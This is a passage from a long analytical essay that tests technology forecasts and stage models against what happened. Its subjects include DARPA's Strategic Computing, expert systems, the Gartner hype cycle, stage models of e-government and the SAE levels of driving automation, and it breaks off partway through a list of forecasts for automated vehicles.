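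The system's slowness alarmed nobody at DARPA, because the developers had not used the fastest machines available and the planners expected parallel computers to close the gap from about 1990. They would probably have been right if speed had been the only problem. But the five systems each pursued their own objective and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers partly solved this with software that inferred what the pilot was trying to do, but they could not get the system to recognise certain enemy manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the assistant would not reach service. Two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that year that the project had often needed technology that did not exist.

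The Navy's planning system for the Pacific Fleet had a narrower job, and the Navy was able to use it. The developers installed it at Pearl Harbor near the operational headquarters, where it received the same data as the fleet's commanders. Officers tried it and told the developers what to change. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 it could do in as little as 90 minutes planning work that used to take 15 hours. One of its expert systems was soon helping to monitor ships across the Pacific while others were still in testing.

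The driverless vehicle did worse than either. It passed its early demonstrations on a test road, and in the summer of 1987 it chose its own route across open country and drove around bushes, gullies and rocks. By then the contractor, Martin Marietta, was spending most of its time preparing for the next demonstration. The Army, the intended customer, had never asked for a robotic vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

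The plan gave no order for the three systems, so their outcomes can't be scored against it. All three reached some kind of capability, but only the Navy's was deployed.

### The case for the programme

Defenders of Strategic Computing say its deadlines were never its main purpose. The Good Science Project argues that the pilot's assistant was useful to DARPA even though no squadron ever flew with it, because trying to build it showed researchers which parts were missing. The same could be said of the driverless vehicle, since vision researchers learned more from its failures on the road than they would have from laboratory tests. Roland and Shiman, who are otherwise critical, think the money was probably spent as effectively as in any government research programme, and more effectively than in most. They put DARPA's usual failure rate at perhaps 85 percent, and by that standard Strategic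 Computing did well to meet its speech and language goals.

Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART, software that planned the loading of military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. The claim is hard to check because DARPA never published an accounting. If it is even roughly true, it supports the programme but counts against the roadmap as a prediction, because DART was not among the applications in the 1983 plan. DARPA added it later, once it was clear that expert systems were good at planning. Kahn had said all along that the possible applications would become clear as the technology developed.

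Another defence of Strategic Computing is that the United States stayed ahead of Japan. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry had launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. The announcement alarmed Congress and helped DARPA get its funding. Japan's project ended much like the American one. By 1992 its engineers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs very fast, but not the conversing, reasoning computer they had planned. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japan's computer research, and report that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. They attribute that lead to many programmes and companies, and note that some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong direction from the start. Both governments had independently funded faster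 machines in the expectation that reasoning and language would follow, which makes it less likely that DARPA's particular managers were to blame for the American shortfall.

These are good reasons to have funded the research, but they are much less reassuring to someone who relied on the timetable, such as an Army planner who expected a robotic scout in the 1990s.

### Expert systems in companies

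Companies bought expert systems throughout the 1980s, and forecasters expected a very large market. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, recalls a prediction of $4 billion a year and reports that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller.

Shorter-term forecasts by people close to the industry were also wrong. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, compared the newsletter's projections for 1989 with its later estimates of actual sales. It had projected sales of 7,000 mid-sized software tools for building expert systems, but later estimated about 4,500. For mainframe tools, it had projected 400 and later estimated about 237. The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, called the method "less than scientific", since the estimates relied on vendors who spoke anonymously, but both errors are large for a forecast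 only one year ahead.

The newsletter's dollar forecast was more accurate. It had projected $25 million in sales of mainframe tools and later estimated that they came to $22 million. The forecast was about 14 percent too high in dollars but nearly 70 percent too high in units, so how accurate a forecaster looks can depend on which of the two they predict.

It also missed how companies would buy. Many settled on one vendor's mainframe tool as their standard, then bought one or a few copies of it and many of the cheaper personal computer versions, so that staff could learn and test ideas first. Harmon admitted that this should have been foreseeable. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that several hundred large or mid-sized systems were by then doing important work, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as help desks and equipment repair. It said expert systems were just beginning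 to spread throughout whole companies and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and traced a number of them by telephone to find out how each had fared by 1992. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. Systems generally failed because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they performed poorly or did not save money.

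The true survival rate may have been lower than reported, because the published catalogue contained systems that companies were willing to publicise. Gill's abstract does not compare the result with ordinary business software from the same years, though companies also abandon some of that software within five years. Many companies remained enthusiastic about the technology and went on building new systems, so the finding does not mean that they gave up on it.

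Even with those cautions, the result is a problem for any staged forecast of how a technology spreads. Nolan's stage model and most later ones describe organisations that move forward or, at worst, stay where they are. Most systems in Gill's sample had reached real use and then dropped out of it, often for reasons unrelated to whether the software worked. An adoption rate measured in 1987 would have included all of them as progress.

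XCON did one job that Digital had to do for every order, the savings were easy to count, and the company had a reason to keep paying people to update the rules as its products changed. Few systems that companies built at the height of the enthusiasm had all three advantages.

The market-research firm INPUT described most of these problems early, in *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), written for managers of computing departments. It reported few practical applications so far. It warned that expert systems tended to fail near the edges of their narrow subjects, with no sign that they had reached them, and needed excessive maintenance. It advised companies to start with a problem that was not critical, because a system might not work "and you may not know it".

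INPUT also made a forecast, based on a remark it attributed to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer. According to the remark, people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it when it disappoints them. INPUT's analysts were certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle, but were much less sure how far through it the systems already were.

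## The Gartner hype cycle

In 1995, ten years after INPUT's forecast, Jackie Fenn of Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm, drew a similar cycle as a curve for new technologies in general. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to a computing department. Fenn's curve ends with a recovery, whereas Fosdick did not assume that the usefulness would follow.

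Fenn told Out-Law News (2005) that the pattern "resonated so deeply with technology planners" that they asked for an update the next year. Gartner has updated it every year since, and now has more than 130 hype cycles for different industries and fields. The best known, the yearly chart for emerging technologies, combines a stage model with a roadmap, because it gives each technology a position in a fixed sequence and an estimate of the years until it reaches the last stage.

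### Five phases and two curves

Gartner's hype cycle has five stages, which a hypothetical laundry-folding robot can illustrate. At the *innovation trigger*, an engineer demonstrates the robot and the video spreads, although nobody can buy the robot yet. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, newspapers predict the end of housework, start-ups raise money and a few hotels buy expensive early machines. In the *trough of disillusionment*, the machines jam on fitted sheets, newspapers report the problems and several start-ups fail. On the *slope of enlightenment*, the surviving makers improve the robot and hotels learn that it handles towels well. The robot reaches the *plateau of productivity* when ordinary hotels start buying it. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), the firm's guide for clients, puts adoption at about 30 percent of the target audience at the start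 of the plateau and often well below 5 percent at the start of the slope.

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains the curve as the sum of two others. One, for excitement, is a bell curve that rises quickly and collapses. The other, for the technology's maturity, is an S-curve like the one Nolan saw in computing budgets. For example, if excitement about the laundry robot is 80 in year 2, 10 in year 5 and 0 in year 10, and its maturity is 0, 10 and 50 in those years, the totals are 80, 20 and 50, which form a peak, a trough and a plateau.

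Other numbers give other shapes. If the robot never matures, the totals are 80, 10 and 0, and there is no recovery. If excitement stays low, at 10, 10 and 0, while maturity goes from 5 to 20 to 50, the total rises from 15 to 30 to 50 without a peak. Gartner draws the same shape for every technology, which Linden and Fenn justified by saying that people stay the same whatever the technology. That is a fair explanation of why excitement turns to disappointment, but it doesn't explain the recovery, which depends on whether engineers can make the technology work.

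The hype cycle adds a curve for excitement to a curve for maturity, which are different quantities, so the sum has no natural unit. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) builds a mathematical model from two such curves, and the model roughly matches the history of research on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens. The paper notes that researchers had so far had little success verifying the hype cycle itself.

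### Positions, labels and purpose

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Linden and Fenn explained that analysts go mainly by the level of hype at first, then give more weight to performance and adoption as evidence of them comes in. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs. But according to Design News' *These Are the Most Hyped Technologies of 2018* (2018), Gartner has never released its full method, so outsiders can't repeat a placement. In 2018 Gartner chose 35 technologies for the chart from more than 2,000.

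Gartner also labels each technology by the time left until mainstream adoption: up to two years, two to five, five to ten, more than ten, or "obsolete before plateau" (Financial Advisor, 2017).

Gartner says the chart helps clients decide when to adopt a technology, and warns them against buying one because it is fashionable or ignoring one because it no longer is. That advice is sensible even without the curve. But Gartner also says on its website that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast. Linden and Fenn were more modest in 2003, recommending that companies use other tools, such as scorecards, to choose between technologies.

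### Whether technologies go through all five phases

The hype cycle's testable claim is that a technology goes through all five phases. Scoring their order would be meaningless because the phases could hardly happen in the wrong order. A trough has to follow a peak, and 30 percent adoption has to follow 5 percent.

Gartner's guide listed many ways the hype cycle fails. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, bypass the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts", such as interactive television, work but never attract enough users. Some technologies become obsolete early, and others shrink to a niche, as expert systems had. The guide still called the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable", though whether it is typical depends on how common these exceptions are.

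Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and search requests, as a measure of interest. If Gartner's placements reflect public attention, both counts should be highest around the year Gartner puts a technology at the peak. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and advised the firm to put a mathematical model with measured inputs behind its curve.

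*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) used the same 46 technologies and three test cases, and reported inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. Because the data overlap, the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. Seven years is also short compared with the life of a power station. Gartner's guide allows slow technologies one or two decades, so one that had not finished the cycle by 2009 might still have been on course. This objection applies less to the comparison with news and searches, which only tests whether attention and position on the cycle move together from year to year.

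*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reprinted in Machine Learning Times, looked at many more technologies. Despite the title, its main analysis covers the seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 technologies appeared on them, more than 50 of them for only one year. In a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He argued that people believe in the curve because it has the plot of a hero's journey, and because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

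The best objection to Mullany's count comes from *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter. Several commenters complained that Mullany had tracked the names of technologies rather than the technologies themselves. Mesh networks, in which devices pass data along to one another, never became the neighbourhood internet that enthusiasts had expected. But one commenter pointed out that 64 million gas and electricity meters were in operation, and nearly all of them used mesh networks to report to the utility. This objection lowers the number of real failures, but it does little to support the hype cycle, because a technology that comes into use inside another product hasn't climbed the slope as Gartner describes.

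The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. If the four in ten that do rise are the same technologies as the fifth that complete the cycle, only about half of breakthrough technologies reach the trough (0.2 divided by 0.4). The column gives no sample size or criterion for wide use, so these figures are rough, but they would have to be far off for the full cycle to be the usual path.

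*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports a contrary result, crediting Kaivo-oja and colleagues with showing that most of 151 technologies moved through all five stages. Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen did study 151 technologies in *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020), using Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. But their abstract describes indices for ranking technologies and spotting weak signals, which is not obviously a test of the stages. Gartner's own analysts also placed the technologies on those charts, and analysts who believe in the curve will tend to move technologies along it, so steady progress partly reflects their belief. The Economist used Gartner's placements too, and the cycle still looked rare, which makes its result more telling.

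### Two technologies, year by year

Gartner did comparatively well at predicting the path of cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the internet. In a release carried by PresseBox (2010), Fenn said it had just passed the peak and would soon disappoint business users. Gartner expected it to reach the mainstream in less than five years. APMdigest's *Gartner Releases 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012) listed it among the fastest-moving technologies on the chart. WHYY's *Believe the hype* reports that Hung LeHong, another Gartner analyst, saw "negative hype" around it. In August 2014, The Register (2014) reported that it was in the trough.

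These positions fit the curve, and Mullany named cloud computing as one of a handful of technologies that had followed it fairly predictably. The Economist, however, looking at much the same years, cited cloud computing as a technology that rose in "a pretty straight line", with no euphoria and no bust. Gartner has no published threshold for how much disappointment makes a trough, so nobody can say who is right, and the same problem affects every count of how many technologies follow the curve.

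In 2010, Gartner expected cloud computing to be mainstream by 2015. In 2014, it placed cloud computing in the trough, where a technology has usually reached less than 5 percent of its market, by the firm's own rule of thumb. That would have left about a year to reach 30 percent, so the 2010 forecast and the 2014 position can hardly both have been right.

Big data, the analysis of very large datasets, left Gartner's chart before reaching the plateau. GovLoop's *Gartner's 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012) reports that Gartner expected it to get there in two to five years, between 2014 and 2017. In 2014 it was heading for the trough. In 2015 Gartner removed it from the chart, "ostensibly" because it had become so pervasive, according to BigDATAwire's *'Smart Machines' Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016).

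If big data had really come into everyday use, the time label was right, but the technology got there from just past the peak in about a year, which left hardly any time for a trough or a slope. If it was in trouble instead, the phases may have been right, but Gartner stopped charting it before anyone could see a recovery. Neither explanation supports both the phases and the time label.

### Why the missing technologies matter

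Suppose ten technologies are at the peak one year, and over the next few years Gartner drops seven from the chart while three reach the slope of enlightenment. A manager who looks only at the latest chart sees three technologies that all recovered from a setback. The real recovery rate is at most three in ten, unless some of the dropped technologies also succeeded.

Technologies added to the chart late have the same effect. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on it in 2006, already on the slope. A reader of that edition would naturally have assumed they had been through the trough.

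Gartner's chart is for *emerging* technologies and has limited space, so the firm has to remove some every year. A technology may also move to one of the other hype cycles. But Gartner removes successes and failures alike, so anyone testing the curve would have to find out separately what became of each technology, as Gill did for expert systems.

### Whether the time labels come true

Gartner's estimates of time to mainstream adoption can be right even when its phases are wrong, as with media tablets. In 2010, the year Apple launched the iPad, Gartner placed tablets at the peak of the hype cycle and less than five years from the mainstream. By 2012 they were on the slope of enlightenment, and NEXT Conference's *The Gartner Hype Cycle* (2012) called this one of the fastest transitions in a decade of charts. The estimate looks good in hindsight, but iPad sales grew strongly throughout those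 two years, so it is hard to identify a period of disillusionment between the two phases.

By contrast, Gartner's first chart, in 1995, showed speech recognition already approaching the plateau. DARPA's programme had ended only two years earlier, and Gartner may have mistaken the arrival of the capability for the start of wide use. In 2003 Linden and Fenn of Gartner gave desktop speech recognition as an example of a technology in the trough, although they thought speech recognition was further along in call centres. Mullany puts the technology's full maturity decades after 1995.

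Most labels are harder to check than these. "More than ten years" has no upper limit, so a technology with that label can arrive too early but never too late. Gartner gave it to quantum computing and the internet of things in 2012. Gartner also issues new labels every year. In 2011 it put "consumerization", the use of consumer devices and services at work, five to ten years from the plateau, and in 2012 it cut that to two to five. Annual updates are useful to clients, but the first label is the one to check, because a technology could stay "five to ten years" away for a decade without any single chart looking wrong.

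Gartner's people have also given very different accounts of how long the whole cycle takes. Linden and Fenn said two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Mark Raskino, Fenn's co-author on a book about the hype cycle, told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. Outside Gartner, Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, says that 31 percent of technologies at the peak reach mainstream adoption, and that these take more than seven years on average, but gives no source for these figures. If seven years from the peak is about right, a label of two to five years on a technology at the peak is usually too optimistic.

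### The defence that it only describes expectations

Gartner's defenders can reply that the chart was never meant to predict deployment. Roe (2012) reports in *Gartner* that Fenn and LeHong said in 2012 that they were measuring the hype around technologies. On this view, a technology in the trough can sell well without contradicting the chart, because the trough refers to what people expect.

This is a good defence of the left half of the curve. Fosdick's original point, that publicity runs ahead of usefulness, has held up well, and both the railway mania and the dotcom crash fit it. But Gartner defines the plateau by adoption, and its labels give the number of years until a technology gets there, so the right half is a claim about deployment. The defence also doesn't address Steinert and Leifer's criticism, because their outside data measured attention.

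### AI on the curve

Gartner's changing names for AI technologies make them hard to follow from one chart to the next. In 2016 natural language question answering, a close relative of the chatbot, was entering the trough, according to Technology Decisions' *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (2016). Programs that answer questions in ordinary language later became hugely popular, but by then Gartner was tracking them as generative AI, so anyone following the old name would have recorded a failure. For robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps in other programs' screens, Gartner's numerical forecasts are a much better test of its predictions than a position on the curve.

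Goldman (2024) notes in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that generative AI appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report as early as 2020. In August 2023 Gartner announced that the technology had reached the peak, and a year later that it was past the peak. Gartner's 2025 chart for AI put it in the trough. So far it has gone through the phases quickly and as predicted.

Use by companies rose instead. In the summer of 2024 The Economist cited a US Census Bureau survey in which about 5 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services, slightly down from earlier that year. By August 2025 the share in the same survey was nearly 10 percent. The survey covers all kinds of AI, but generative AI probably accounts for much of the increase. A manager who took the trough to mean that companies were giving up on the technology would have been misled.

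AI agents have been through the hype cycle before. In a 1996 paper quoted by Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based organisation that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. Linden and Fenn listed intelligent agents among their phoenix technologies in 2003. Interest rose again in the 2000s with the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by programs that would carry out tasks for people, and then faded. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that business applications would "collapse" as agents took over their logic.

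Gartner (2025) names agents as one of the technologies behind "autonomous business" and put them at the peak of its 2025 chart for AI. On the curve, a trough comes next and then a recovery. The earlier rounds of hype support the trough, but are little guide to how long or deep it would be. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen warn against reading too much into the agents' past, because neural networks also went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. The earlier agents and the neural networks of the 1990s had both disappointed people, but faster chips and far more data later made neural networks work. Gartner's curve does not include that kind of information.

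## Stage models of online government

*Gartner's Four Phases of E-Government Model* (Baum and Di Maio, 2000) divides the development of government websites into presence, interaction, transaction and transformation. A government first puts up a website, then lets people send it questions and requests, then takes applications and payments, and finally reorganises itself so that citizens no longer need to know which department does what. The model has no equivalent of the trough of disillusionment in Gartner's hype cycle.

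The best-known academic version came a year later, in Layne and Lee's *Developing fully functional E-government* (2001). They wanted to help public administrators whose online projects had a reputation for being chaotic and unmanageable. Like Nolan, they proposed "stages of growth", based on the government websites of the time.

### From catalogue to one-stop shop

Someone opening a café would notice Layne and Lee's four stages as follows:

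- **Catalogue.** The city's website explains which licence a café needs and has a form to print out.
- **Transaction.** The owner fills in the form and pays on the website, and the application goes straight into the city's own records.
- **Vertical integration.** The city's licensing system exchanges data with the state and national systems that do the same job, so the state's food inspectors learn about the café without a second form.
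- **Horizontal integration.** Systems that do different jobs exchange data too. One application gets the owner a licence, a tax registration and permission to put tables on the pavement.

Layne and Lee expected vertical integration to come before horizontal integration, because offices that do the same job at different levels of government have more in common than offices that do different jobs.

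The first step, from publishing information online to taking payments, was almost certain to happen in the predicted order, because a city can't sensibly take payment for a licence on a website that never mentions the licence. The integration stages are less tied to the earlier ones because they concern the systems behind the website. American police forces could search the FBI's national crime database from 1967, decades before any city had a website, so a service can reach vertical integration without going through the two earlier stages.

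Layne and Lee gave no dates, but others did. *Across the Digital Nation* (2001), a column in Washington Technology, a trade magazine for government contractors, used the same four phases as Gartner and predicted that government organisations would enter the transformation phase within five years. Five years later, *Turbo-Charging E-Government* (2006), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that most governments and agencies had made progress towards the second stage of its own model, in which people can pay a parking ticket or renew a driving licence online. They had been slow to reach the third, a website organised around what citizens need, so the 2001 forecast was wrong, at least for most of government.

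### What American local governments offered

David Coursey and Donald Norris tested the models in *Models of E-Government: Are They Correct?* (2008), using three surveys of American local governments by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for the people who run them. Norris, Fletcher and Holden reported on the first survey, from 2000, in *Is Your Local Government Plugged In?* (2001). It drew 1,881 replies. ICMA's *Electronic Government 2002* drew 4,123 replies, and its *Electronic Government 2004* drew 3,410. The table adds a later survey, ICMA's *Electronic Government 2011*.

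| Percentage of local governments | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a website | 83 | 74 | 91 | 97 |
| Publish council agendas or minutes | not given | not given | 76 | 93 |
| Take requests for services, such as pothole repair | 18 | 31 | 30 | 57 |
| Take permit applications | not given | 9 | 10 | 34 |
| Take payment of utility bills | 2 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| Take payment of taxes | 3 | 5 | 9 | 36 |

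The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2002 and 2004 surveys included towns with as few as 2,500 people, while the 2000 and 2011 surveys mostly left out towns with fewer than 10,000. That probably explains why the share of governments with a website appears to fall between 2000 and 2002. The percentages for services in 2000 are shares of the governments that had a website.

Coursey and Norris found that local governments mostly published information online and offered a few transactions, with almost no sign of the later stages. Governments kept their counter and postal services when they added online ones. In 2004, 95 percent of the governments with online services still offered a paper alternative for most of those services. Coursey and Norris concluded that the models were intuitively appealing but speculative.

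They were right about the years they studied, but online transactions came later. By 2011 more than half of the governments that replied accepted utility payments online. The true share may have been lower, because only 30 percent of those surveyed replied, and governments that were proud of their websites may have been more likely to do so. But some cities don't run a utility or collect property tax, so the figures could not have reached 100 percent.

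The governments' own plans were too optimistic about timing. In 2000, about a third of those that had a website or expected one within a year planned to take utility payments on it. Four years later, a survey that included smaller towns found that 9 percent of local governments did so. The share passed the planned level sometime between 2004 and 2011.

The main obstacles were a lack of money and technical staff, not technology. In 2000, 41 governments already took tax payments online, so the technology existed. When ICMA asked governments about obstacles in 2004, 64 percent named a lack of money and 63 percent a lack of technical staff. About a third had trouble showing that the investment would pay off, and 27 percent saw too little demand. The last two answers suggest that some small towns stayed at the catalogue stage because it suited them, and were not moving toward a later stage.

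Demand was low. The governments estimated that in 2004 an average of 9 percent of residents and businesses paid utility bills online where that service existed, and 22 percent looked at council agendas online. *E-governance and stage models* (Nielsen, 2016) similarly found that people with internet access in 18 European and Asian countries took up private services such as online banking but did not automatically take up public ones. The stage models describe what a government offers, so a city could reach the final stage even if hardly anyone used its services.

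Norris returned to the question in 2013 with Christopher Reddick. According to UMBC, the University of Maryland campus where Norris worked, they found that local e-government had not produced the results that early analysts predicted and was still mainly a way to deliver information and services. Their 2011 survey with ICMA supports this finding. On a scale from 1 (one-way communication) to 5 (mostly interactive), 54 percent of governments rated their website 1 or 2, and only 4 percent rated it 5.

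All of this evidence comes from one series of surveys and largely from one group of researchers. The surveys also show only the share of governments with each feature in a given year, so they can't show whether any particular city published its agendas before it took payments.

### What Dutch municipalities did

Rooks, Matzat and Sadowski (2017), in *An empirical test of stage models of e-government development*, had better data for testing the order of the stages. They followed the online activities of 510 Dutch municipalities from 2004 to 2009, so they could see what each one did from year to year.

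One study used four stages from a classification by Lee. A municipality publishes information in the *informational* stage, and people can ask it for things in the *requests* stage. They get services tailored to them in the *personal* stage and can take part in decisions in the *e-democracy* stage. The municipalities in the study mostly moved through the stages in this order.

Rooks and colleagues found that the order did not hold for single features, such as a particular form or service. Some municipalities had features from a later stage but lacked certain features from an earlier one. If the features lay on one scale, any municipality with an advanced feature would also have all the simpler ones.

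Both results can hold at once. Suppose the informational stage consists of opening hours, council minutes and a street map, and the requests stage consists of forms for potholes, bins and public records. A town that offers opening hours, minutes and the pothole form has two of the three informational features and one of the three request features. Counted by stage, it is moving up in the expected order, even though it has never published a map and may never do so.

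Rooks and colleagues concluded that stage models may help to compare municipalities but can't explain or predict which features a municipality will adopt. Such a model would therefore not help a software company decide whether to build pothole forms or bin forms.

### Why the two tests disagree

The American and Dutch researchers defined the final stages differently. Layne and Lee's last two stages require a city to connect its systems to those of other offices, which have their own budgets, software and rules. A Dutch municipality could reach all four of Lee's stages largely through its own website. Nearly every American city would have scored low on Layne and Lee's scale, however good its website was.

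The American figures look much more orderly when sorted into the Dutch stages. In 2011, 93 percent of local governments published agendas, 57 percent took service requests and 53 percent took utility payments, the closest thing in the survey to a personal service. Only 7 percent ran moderated online discussions. The comparison is rough, because shares across all cities don't show the path of any one city, but it suggests the two countries may not have been very different.

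The result also depends on how features are assigned to stages. In 2002, 71 percent of American local governments let residents communicate online with individual officials and elected representatives, more than twice the share that took pothole repair requests online. The order holds if writing to a councillor counts as a request, but if it counts as e-democracy, the supposed last stage arrived before the second.

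Patergiannaki and Pollalis (2022) found 39 works that each proposed a new model of e-government maturity. Fourteen of the models had four stages, fourteen had five, and the rest had from two to seven. Researchers would probably agree more closely on the number of stages if these were natural steps that every government takes.

Part of the Dutch result may arise because some stages build on earlier ones. A municipality needs a web page before it can take requests on it, so the informational stage could hardly come last. The order of the requests and personal stages is less certain, although a personal service usually needs a way to receive data from the citizen, as a request form does. E-democracy doesn't depend on either of these stages, since a town can run an online debate about a new road without being able to issue a parking permit online, so comparisons involving it are the most informative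 in the Dutch study.

National policy probably helped too. According to *Assessing electronic service delivery in municipalities* (Budding, Faber and Gradus, 2018), the Dutch central government prescribes many municipal tasks but lets municipalities decide how to perform them. Dutch municipalities therefore have similar services to put online. In the mid-2000s the central government also introduced DigiD, a national login that municipalities could use to identify citizens, which made personal services easier to offer. American cities had no equivalent login, and their duties vary from state to state.

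A government can help make a sequence come true by publishing it, as the chip industry did with its roadmaps. In 2013 the responsible Dutch minister announced that citizens and businesses should be able to deal with government online by 2017, and the interior ministry commissioned regular assessments of every municipality. These measures came too late to affect the years Rooks and colleagues studied, but they show how far central steering could go. The average score for services to citizens rose from 51.5 percent in 2014 to 64.6 percent in 2016, though in a single year one municipality could score 94 percent and another less than 20.

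Budding and colleagues found that larger and more densely populated municipalities tended to score higher. Size also mattered in the United States, where every surveyed government with at least 500,000 residents had a website in 2000. Some apparent progress through stages may therefore reflect differences in resources. A small town at the stage a city reached ten years ago won't necessarily reach the city's current stage in another ten years.

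The two teams also asked different questions. Coursey and Norris studied how far governments had progressed and counted the empty final stages against the models. Rooks and colleagues studied the order in which municipalities moved through the stages, and a missing last stage is little evidence about that order.

The order score can be perfect even when half of the predicted stages are missing. Suppose that by 2011 American cities had reached the catalogue and transaction stages but neither vertical nor horizontal integration. Five of the six pairs of stages would be in the predicted order, because catalogue came before the other three stages and transaction came before both kinds of integration. The order of vertical and horizontal integration would be undecided, which would not lower the score, so the score would be 1. However, three of the five correct pairs were nearly certain from the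 start, and the undecided pair is the only one Layne and Lee had to argue for.

The missing stages therefore count against Layne and Lee's claim that all the stages would arrive, but not against the order they proposed. The model gives no date for the final stage, so a delay cannot prove it wrong. The lack of a date also makes the model much less useful to a planner. A city manager who read the paper in 2001 and budgeted for a one-stop shop would have been badly served, even though no stage had arrived out of order.

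### Integrated services in 2025 and 2026

A quarter of a century after the models appeared, some governments have integrated some services, but few have done so throughout government. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance after most births without parents having to apply, because the registry office passes the data to the tax authorities. Britain is much further from horizontal integration. Its government reported in January 2025 that a person with a long-term health condition or disability might have to deal with more than 40 services run by nine organisations.

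The European Union aims to make all key public services available online by 2030. This target mostly corresponds to Layne and Lee's second stage, transaction, and as of 2026 it has not been met. Poorer countries have had similar trouble with the later stages. An Indonesian public-service app has grown from 15 features to 145 since 2018, but it remains at the transaction stage because the agencies behind it still don't share their systems.

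In *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop*, Scholta, Mertens and colleagues (2019) proposed two stages beyond the one-stop shop, ending with governments providing services without the citizen filling in any form. They tested the idea on practices in Austria, Estonia and an Australian state. Austria's family allowance is a good example, and it shows that a government can reach the final stage for one benefit while its other services are still two or three stages behind. A single label such as "transaction stage" describes such a government poorly, and forecasts for individual services would be easier to check.

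## Levels of driving automation

The best-known scale for self-driving cars rates individual features, unlike the stage models of online government, which give a whole city one label. SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards for the car industry, published the scale in January 2014. SAE's short summary of the standard, *Automated Driving*, explains that one vehicle can operate at different levels depending on which feature the driver has switched on.

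### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
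| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Some conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Some conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front is level 1. Adding automatic steering makes it level 2, but a driver using it on the motorway still has to watch the traffic. At level 3 the driver may watch a film, but has to take the wheel when an alarm sounds. At level 4 the driver could sleep, because the car deals with the situation itself if nobody responds, for instance by pulling over.

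The levels are based on how much responsibility the driver keeps, not on how many roads the car can handle. A car that needs its driver's supervision is level 2 even though it can cross a continent, while a shuttle that circles one car park with nobody aboard is level 4.

### How the scale became a timetable

SAE stated that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". But in the same summary it also referred to "a step-wise progression through the levels". A scale numbered from 0 to 5 also looks like a release schedule, and carmakers and consultants soon used it as one.

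Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, collected 28 sources on when the higher levels would arrive and what they would cost. Among the dated forecasts were these:

- Three works published between 2015 and 2019 expected level 4 vehicles by 2025 and level 5 by the mid-2030s.
- The executives whom the consultancy McKinsey surveyed for a 2021 article thought level 4 could be ready for motorway driving by 2025, and for driverless taxis in European cities by 2030.
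- The British innovation centre Catapult and Japan's Yano Research Institute put level 3 at 8 percent of new cars in 2030.

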